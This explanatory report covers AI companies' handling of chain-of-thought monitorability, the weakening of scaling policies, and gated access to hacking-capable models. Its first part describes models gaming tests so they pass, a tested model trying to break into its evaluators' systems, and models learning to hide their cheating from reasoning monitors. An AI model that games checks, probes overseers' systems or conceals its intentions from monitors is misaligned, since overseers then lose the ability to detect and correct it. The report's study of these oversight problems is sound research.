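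## Not penalising what models write in their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other models can read this text for signs that a model is cheating or ignoring instructions. In March 2025 OpenAI published evidence that penalising a model in training for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its misconduct, and advised developers against doing so. Anthropic and Google have since treated such penalties as mistakes, and all three companies have admitted applying them by accident.

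### How a penalty can hide misconduct

Companies train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes find reward hacks, which are ways to earn a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the tests so that they always pass. Models also cheat when researchers evaluate them. The UK AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

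Shortcuts are hard to catch by checking a model's work. OpenAI pointed out in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) that nobody can practically review 10,000 lines of complex code by hand. But it found that models often state in their reasoning what they intend to do. A monitor that was given the reasoning was far more accurate than one that was given only the model's actions.

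If developers lower a model's score whenever its reasoning shows an intention to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, which lets it keep the reward for cheating. OpenAI tried this and found that models could quickly learn to hide their intentions while still misbehaving. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi urged developers never to train models this way and said that even a remarkably small amount of this pressure was too much.

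*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 if the monitor had been running. Monitorability is how well someone can detect misconduct by reading a model's reasoning.

### From OpenAI's advice to a shared norm

In July 2025, 41 researchers, led by Korbak and Balesni, published the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They included 22 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and one each from Meta, Amazon and Magic. They called monitorability a "fragile opportunity" and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

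The paper did not bind the companies whose employees signed it, because those employees signed as researchers. A company's stated policy is better evidence of what the company intends to do, and a disclosed training record is better still, because it describes what happened in a particular run.

| Company | Authors of the July 2025 paper | Stated policy | Disclosed training record |
|---|---|---|---|
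| OpenAI | 6 | Said in 2025 that it did not train against reasoning | Graders saw reasoning in some training of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Anthropic | 5 | Made statements about some models, but not in every system card | Reasoning was exposed in training Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview |
| Google DeepMind | 11 | Google said in October 2026 that it did not penalise what models write in their reasoning | A penalty reached the reasoning in one small run |

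In autumn 2025, only OpenAI among four leading labs had said publicly that it did not train against its models' reasoning. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they did. Anthropic then clarified its practice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but did not repeat the statement in its system card for Opus 4.5. The wording of such statements matters because a company could truthfully deny putting "direct" pressure on reasoning while its other training methods changed the reasoning indirectly.

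### The breaches that companies reported

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, in which graders could see a model's reasoning during training. With Claude Opus 4, this apparently happened because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid it. A technical error later exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training attempts. Another error exposed it in about 8% of the attempts used to train Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

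Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued that checking 100 random attempts would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of attempts were faulty, a check of that size would miss all the faulty ones only about 0.02% of the time (0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002), provided the person checking knew what to look for. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood estimated that a reasonably reliable process for catching such faults would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

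OpenAI disclosed its own breach in May 2026, after it built an automated system to search past training runs for the problem. It showed a draft of its report to Redwood Research, whose comments appear in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected grader scored about 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, or fewer if that figure covers only part of the training. OpenAI argued that this had probably done little harm, because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and the models' overall monitorability stayed about the same. In most of its further experiments, OpenAI put more pressure on reasoning than these models had received, and the features it measured did not change substantially. This suggests Zvi's warning about small amounts of pressure was too sweeping.

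Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. It still worried that models might learn to leave out rare statements. For example, if a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised it each time, this would happen in only 15 of every million attempts overall (the review's figure is ten times too high). The model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish, and its average monitorability score would not change. Outsiders can't judge how likely this is without knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI does, which is a commercial secret.

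Google published the clearest figures on what a penalty can do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a run in which Google had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's reasoning. Anca Dragan had also signed the July 2025 paper. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the fuller account in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

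Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. The number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the model was cheating much less. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, this was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

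### Why admitting a breach counts as evidence

A company would report grading its models' reasoning as a breach only if it thought the practice was wrong. Anthropic's disclosures show its standards changing. When it trained Opus 4, released in May 2025, it had not made avoiding the practice a clear priority. By February 2026, it was reporting as an error that reasoning had been exposed to grading in less than 0.01% of attempts.

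The disclosures also had some drawbacks for the companies. Critics had grounds to call Anthropic's processes inadequate after its report, though they also praised its openness. Shortly before OpenAI's admission, Redwood Research had praised the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. OpenAI therefore gave up a favourable reputation that outsiders had no way to disprove. Google gave up less, because its example involved no released model and supported its own policy.

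The companies may also have had other motives, such as getting ahead of a leak or presenting the news alongside reassuring evidence. The public knows only about the breaches that companies found and chose to report. No similar disclosure by Meta, Amazon or xAI is publicly known, which could mean that they had no such accidents, did not look for them, or do not follow the norm.

### What outsiders can check

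Customers usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI gives them only summaries and that some Anthropic models leave the reasoning out by default. Companies withhold it because rivals could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. Some outside testers get more access. For instance, METR received raw reasoning from the companies that took part in a trial risk assessment in early 2026.

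Even the full text would not show how a company had trained the model. Davies and Bearman say outsiders often cannot verify whether training put pressure on reasoning, and companies are reluctant to disclose details of their training. They therefore recommend that companies report the results, such as whether reasoning is readable, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, and how much it helps a monitor. Their audit found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported fully on how much reasoning helps a monitor, but only partly on the other two. The companies also used different measures, so their results are hard to compare.

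A company can also follow the norm and still end up with misleading reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several causes besides direct penalties, including flawed rewards. Another is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training on answers can change the reasoning too. In a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research describes a project that scored only a model's actions during reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that an earlier stage of training put some pressure on its reasoning. Redwood Research thinks these indirect effects may well matter more than the small accidents companies have reported, and warns campaigners and company staff against focusing too heavily on direct penalties.

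### Models that need to write less

The norm is useful only while models write down their important reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though it still found the model's reasoning readable and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

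Davies and Bearman report that frontier models can increasingly perform as well while writing down less of their reasoning, or none of it. A company's models could therefore write down less of the reasoning that matters even if the company never penalised what they wrote. According to press reports, GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Davies and Bearman warn that if models moved entirely to internal reasoning, monitoring written reasoning would become impossible, and nothing would replace it unless other methods came to provide similar insight.

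Models are also getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Earlier work by OpenAI found that this control weakened with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning, but OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control than its predecessors. Google found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this ability than any current model, so Google's result is less reassuring than it sounds. Models that can hide their thinking won't necessarily do so, but the ability makes their reasoning less reliable evidence for monitoring.

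Some researchers want to go further than avoiding penalties and reward models for reasoning that helps others predict their behaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method for doing this that improved monitorability in several settings, but researchers do not yet know how well the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Rewarding reasoning also puts pressure on it, which the norm was meant to prevent, though the aim is to make the model reveal more. Other researchers want companies to promise not to adopt model designs that need less written reasoning unless they can show that monitoring will still work.

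### How the norm fares on the six tests

There is good evidence that the norm spread between companies. OpenAI published its experiment first, and Bowen Baker, who led it, was also a senior author of the July 2025 paper with colleagues from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No law required the practice, and no government requested it. However, all three companies faced the same problem because they were building reasoning models, and each could have reached the same conclusion from OpenAI's published results. Anthropic's uncertainty over Opus 4 suggests it had not already settled on the norm on its own.

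The practice takes little effort. A company has to keep graders from seeing the reasoning and check that they don't, which for Redwood Research's proposed process meant weeks of work rather than months. The practice has changed some company decisions. Google hid the reasoning from its grader, and OpenAI built its detection system and repeated some training to look for damage. But no company is known to have withdrawn or delayed a model because a grader had seen the model's reasoning.

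No company has yet had to choose between keeping the norm and releasing an important product. The closest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released despite the fall in monitorability. The release did not break a rule against penalising reasoning, but it suggests that OpenAI would not give up a more capable model to keep its reasoning readable. Outside confirmation remains partial. Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence before publication and persuaded the company to add missing information, but still had to take some of its claims on trust.

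## How scaling policies were revised and weakened

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its scaling policy and dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had loosened parts of theirs in 2025. A study of these revisions found that companies often failed to tell readers what they had changed, especially when a change weakened a commitment.

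### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

The pause commitment always had an exception. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to a catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also have urged the US government to act. GovAI notes that this exception was in a footnote, and that Anthropic did not correct the many people who thought the commitment was binding.

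Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the pause commitment with four measures.

- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explain why the company went ahead. They include unreleased models that pose significant extra risk.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as hard commitments.
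- Recommendations to the industry describe what all frontier developers should do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow them alone.
- Commitments about competitors include a promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost.

In version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against biological misuse, its anonymous channel for staff to report breaches, and a roughly yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. But it withdrew some promises about future models. It turned its promise to protect model weights from state-backed thieves into a recommendation to the industry. It also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

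Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still choose to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) guarantees fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 promised them to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 was still at the top of Anthropic's list of versions on 2 December 2026.

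### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's main argument was that one company cannot make the industry safe. It said that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The promise had not been tested when Anthropic withdrew it, since by the company's own account this situation had "not yet arisen".

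Anthropic's experience since 2023 had also been disappointing. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, and the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for more capable models may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND describes its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would undermine the policy's purpose. It still considered the old policy a partial success, citing its own biological classifiers and its rivals' similar policies.

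The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could bring heavy burdens or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

Critics complained that Anthropic had made the promise look firmer than it was, and some lost trust in its other commitments. GovAI's researchers also reacted negatively at first, because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They later became more positive, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. They argued that openly withdrawing the promise was better than leaving in place one that Anthropic would not keep, or an escape clause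 that gave it a reason to play down the risk it was adding. They also valued the new reports, although Anthropic still largely judges itself.

GovAI makes a good case for withdrawing a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, but it does not address the people who relied on that promise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and the pause commitment was among its best-known ones.

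### What the new measures have produced

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that over 11 months the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its biological weapons classifiers, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). The company also downgraded its verdict from February. Disclosing this probably shows that Anthropic cared about more than appearances, but the gap affected safeguards it had promised in version 3.0 to maintain.

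METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its next review, along with the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said publishing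 it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence.

Progress on the Roadmap is easier to track but is weaker evidence, because Anthropic sets the goals. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched its planned experimental security projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it was also early in meeting its goal of outdoing its bug bounty participants. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October Roadmap added a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

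On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models", according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The declaration fits the argument about incentives, because crossing the threshold could no longer force a pause. But the company was also selling shares, and securities law requires disclosure of important risks.

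Later that month, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic paused without having committed to do so, but it alone decides when the pause ends.

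### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic was not the only company to make its safeguards depend on what competitors did.

| Policy | Condition | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | It may not adopt the measures itself |
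| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its requirements |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | All rivals with highly capable models can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | It must match their overall safety, and delay its models until it does |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | It must make such an argument itself, and delay its models until it can or loses its lead |

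OpenAI's clause included a promise that, before adjusting its requirements, the company would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

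The older clauses start from strong safeguards and let a company weaken them if its rivals are careless, so if three companies adopt such clauses, one careless company can release the other two from their promises. Anthropic's 2026 clauses start from weaker safeguards and require stronger ones if its rivals are careful. If all three companies adopted clauses like these, they could all keep their promises without ever strengthening their safeguards, because each would be waiting for the others.

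Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards at similar cost avoids this deadlock, because only one rival has to act first. It is effectively a written promise to copy good practice, and GovAI has encouraged other companies to make the same promise. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model while it catches up, and Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence about a rival is strong enough.

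### Whether other companies followed

GovAI warned that other companies might use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding new reports. The Future of Life Institute found that by June, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from promises to pause. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' policies, which helps show whether Anthropic's decision caused these retreats. The table gives the number of commitments affected by some of these revisions.

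| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

OpenAI made its revision before Anthropic's version 3.0 existed, so it could not have been following Anthropic's example. Zhu's full data also show no general rush to weaken policies in 2026. Excluding Anthropic, about 60% of that year's changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 75% in earlier revisions. But the two groups contain different companies, and the counts treat a dropped pause commitment the same as a minor loosening. The companies more likely weakened their policies because of competition than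 because they copied each other.

There is also little sign that others copied the Risk Reports or the Roadmap. GovAI wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Google publishes safety reports on its models, but it started before Anthropic published its first Risk Report. Some companies may give regulators similar information privately, since California and the EU now require reports on catastrophic risk.

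Amodei believes Anthropic influences its rivals partly through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects some candidates name a practice just to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI while its own safety standards remain "woefully inadequate".

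### What companies did not disclose

Zhu collected every public version of twelve companies' policies, including the five companies that had published only one. The study tracked each of 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions. It counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, how firmly it bound the company, or what a test result would trigger.

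Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. If those are included, just under half of all changes were weakenings. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% figure to 70%.

The study then checked whether a reader could learn about each change from the company's own announcement or list of changes. Suppose a company makes ten material changes. It describes four clearly enough for a reader to know what changed and in which direction. For three more, it mentions only the general subject, for example by saying it has updated its testing rules when it has halved how often it tests. It leaves out the other three. Six of the ten changes (60%) are undisclosed on a strict reading, which requires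 a clear description, and three (30%) are undisclosed on a lenient reading, which accepts a mention of the subject.

Zhu's results were close to this example. Companies left 64% of 392 material changes undisclosed on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. On the strict reading, companies left 70% of weakenings undisclosed, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not claim that companies hid the weakenings deliberately. Employees may describe a new commitment they are proud of more carefully than one the company has loosened.

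Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by AI doubling the pace of progress compared with 2020 to 2024. It later removed the figure and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, but later made this discretionary, and its twelve-item list of changes omitted this. Anthropic explained version 3.0 of its scaling policy at length but left 58 of the 86 material changes undisclosed on the strict reading. One of the undisclosed changes removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

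AI models did most of the coding. Claude assisted with the first pass over all 710 commitments, and Zhu then judged 244 individually and spot-checked the rest before making further corrections. No other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty as a check. They agreed with the final codes on 94% of the lenient decisions but often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so the lenient figure is more reliable than the strict one. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was one of the companies studied, so independent human coding would be a useful check.

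California's law now requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their framework. On the strict reading, the undisclosed share was 60% for revisions before 2026 and 67% for later ones. There are too few revisions to judge the law's effect, but a company can explain why it changed a policy without listing the changes.

### Learning or decay

A company may loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule works badly, or because the rule has become inconvenient. Anthropic's repeated revisions of its policy include examples of both.

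In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped its fixed sixfold safety margin. The company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the margin. It said the short interval encouraged rushed testing. This looks mostly like learning, because the company admitted its failures and no release is known to have depended on the change.

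The revision of 14 May 2025 is more suspicious because Anthropic narrowed a rule just before it had to meet it. Anthropic decided that its stricter security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, then applied that standard for the first time later the same month. It argued that misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from a theft, which may be true.

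The timing of version 3.0 raises a similar doubt. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, so it was still studying the danger, but it no longer had to show that it had reduced it to an acceptable level.

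In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the threshold for automated research. Under the new definition, a model would not cross it if AI tools only kept progress from slowing down. Four months later Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold, although the change could have been a way to avoid doing so.

Outsiders could judge such cases more easily if companies said in advance what evidence would lead them to change a rule. A company that loosened the rule without that evidence would then have more to explain.

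### Marked-up copies

Anthropic has published marked-up copies, which show every deletion and addition, for five of the eight revisions to its scaling policy. Zhu found no other company that does this. For the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but Anthropic's written summaries did not disclose two of them, on a strict reading.

Other companies could adopt this practice almost immediately, because ordinary software can compare two documents in minutes. The main drawback for a company is that readers can see every promise it has loosened. Marked-up copies don't separate important changes from trivial ones or show whether a change weakened a commitment. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment.

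Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of version 3.0, the largest revision of its scaling policy. Because the company had rewritten the whole policy, such a copy would have shown changes almost everywhere. Readers would have learned more from a table showing whether Anthropic had kept, changed or dropped each old commitment.

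## Restricted access to models skilled at hacking

AI companies restricted access to some of their new models while loosening their promises about future ones. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offered models for advanced hacking work only to users they had approved. OpenAI opened its programme two months before Anthropic announced a similar one in April, though Anthropic's announcement got so much attention that its rivals seemed to be following it.

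### How access began and widened

Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing. Someone repairing a program may ask for an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of a flaw, to check that the repair holds, and a criminal can send an identical request. Because companies could tell little about a request's purpose from its wording, they began to check who was asking.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, when its best hacking model was GPT-5.3-Codex. Classifiers screened everyone's requests for signs of an attack. Defenders could verify their identity to face fewer restrictions, and research teams that needed fewer still could ask to join an invitation-only programme, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). OpenAI still prohibited users with trusted access from stealing data, making malware or testing systems without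 permission.

Anthropic went further on 7 April by keeping an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted to test new safeguards on a weaker model before offering the public anything as capable.

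A week later OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but only those who passed further checks could get the new model.

On 7 May OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the levels of access using one known flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the exploit and ran it against a live target. OpenAI had trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

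Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June. A week later it released one model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers pass requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the hacking safeguards lifted.

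Google followed on 21 July with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small, cheap model for governments and trusted partners. They could use it only inside CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws (Popa and Flynn, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*). According to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), by September Google had more than 650 partners in what it now called the Fairwind Program.

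The latest restricted release is OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a small group of approved customers on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as Critical, the level above High in its scaling policy. By then, Google had begun offering vetted defenders its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the usual hacking safeguards, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

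### How the companies choose users

The three programmes differ most in whether individuals can join. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | Fairwind Program |
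| Levels | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access | Blue, for general models with fewer restrictions, and Red, for specialised hacking models | One programme, in which some partners get the specialised model |
| Who can join | Individuals and organisations for Defense Access, and only organisations for the other two | Individuals and organisations | Organisations, with governments, critical infrastructure and major technology platforms first |
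| Main checks | Identity or business registration, and account security; proof of security work for Red Team Access | Identity, account security and legal attestations | Background checks on an organisation's security history and ethical record |
| What stays off limits | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference | Work outside the approved use | Work other than defence and academic research, and reselling access |

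Anthropic asks applicants for more evidence when the work is more dangerous. An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a photo ID and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic limits each organisation to 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, which is for teams that test systems such as power grids.

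The levels also differ greatly in what the models will do. OpenAI tested how often its models completed requests for advanced work such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, released to Daybreak Red users in August, completed 95% of them. The general model completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2% under Daybreak Blue. Blue removes a separate screening system but keeps the refusals the model learned in training, so the model helps with routine defence but rarely completes these requests.

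OpenAI's published examples show that it loosened its limits. In May it said that its safeguards for verified defenders would continue to block credential theft. In August it said that GPT-5.6-Cyber would write a tool to bypass a Mac's password protection and decrypt browser cookies, which GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused to do, and presented this as an improvement. A legitimate tester might need such a tool, but the request gave no reason, so safety depended almost entirely on OpenAI having approved the right user.

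Companies can also restrict what a user receives. In August Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), users see the findings but cannot give the model other instructions. This makes it harder to obtain a finished exploit, but a list of flaws still helps an attacker who manages to scan someone else's code.

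### Copying or a common cause

The claim that OpenAI copied Anthropic is based on events over a few weeks in April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" shortly before OpenAI restricted access to a hacking model of its own. AppSec Santa (2026) quotes TechCrunch, which accused OpenAI in a headline of "dissing" Anthropic and then doing what Anthropic had done, and concludes that OpenAI had adopted Anthropic's approach within two weeks.

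The dates do not support this. OpenAI's programme had existed since February, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users from its launch. An update to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* cites a source who said that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small set of companies in that programme. Altman's remark may show that OpenAI was inconsistent, but it is not evidence of where OpenAI got the idea.

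A common cause explains the timing better. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly had models of similar hacking skill within weeks of each other, and each had to decide what to do about it. On CyberGym, which tests how well models reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Anthropic's previous best model 66.6%, according to paath's *Claude Mythos Preview & Project Glasswing*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks after Mythos Preview, scored 81.8%, and a later version of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Each company reported its own scores, so small differences mean little.

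Anthropic and OpenAI at first restricted access in different ways. Anthropic withheld a whole general-purpose model. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called this a departure from earlier releases of such models. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards to everyone and restricted only a version that refused fewer requests. In June, Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If either company copied the other's design, it was more likely Anthropic.

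Anthropic's October tiers also resemble OpenAI's, but the similarities are too general to show copying. Both companies now verify individuals and reserve offensive work for a stricter level. Anthropic had announced in April that it would set up a verification programme, and the division between defenders and red teams is much older than either company.

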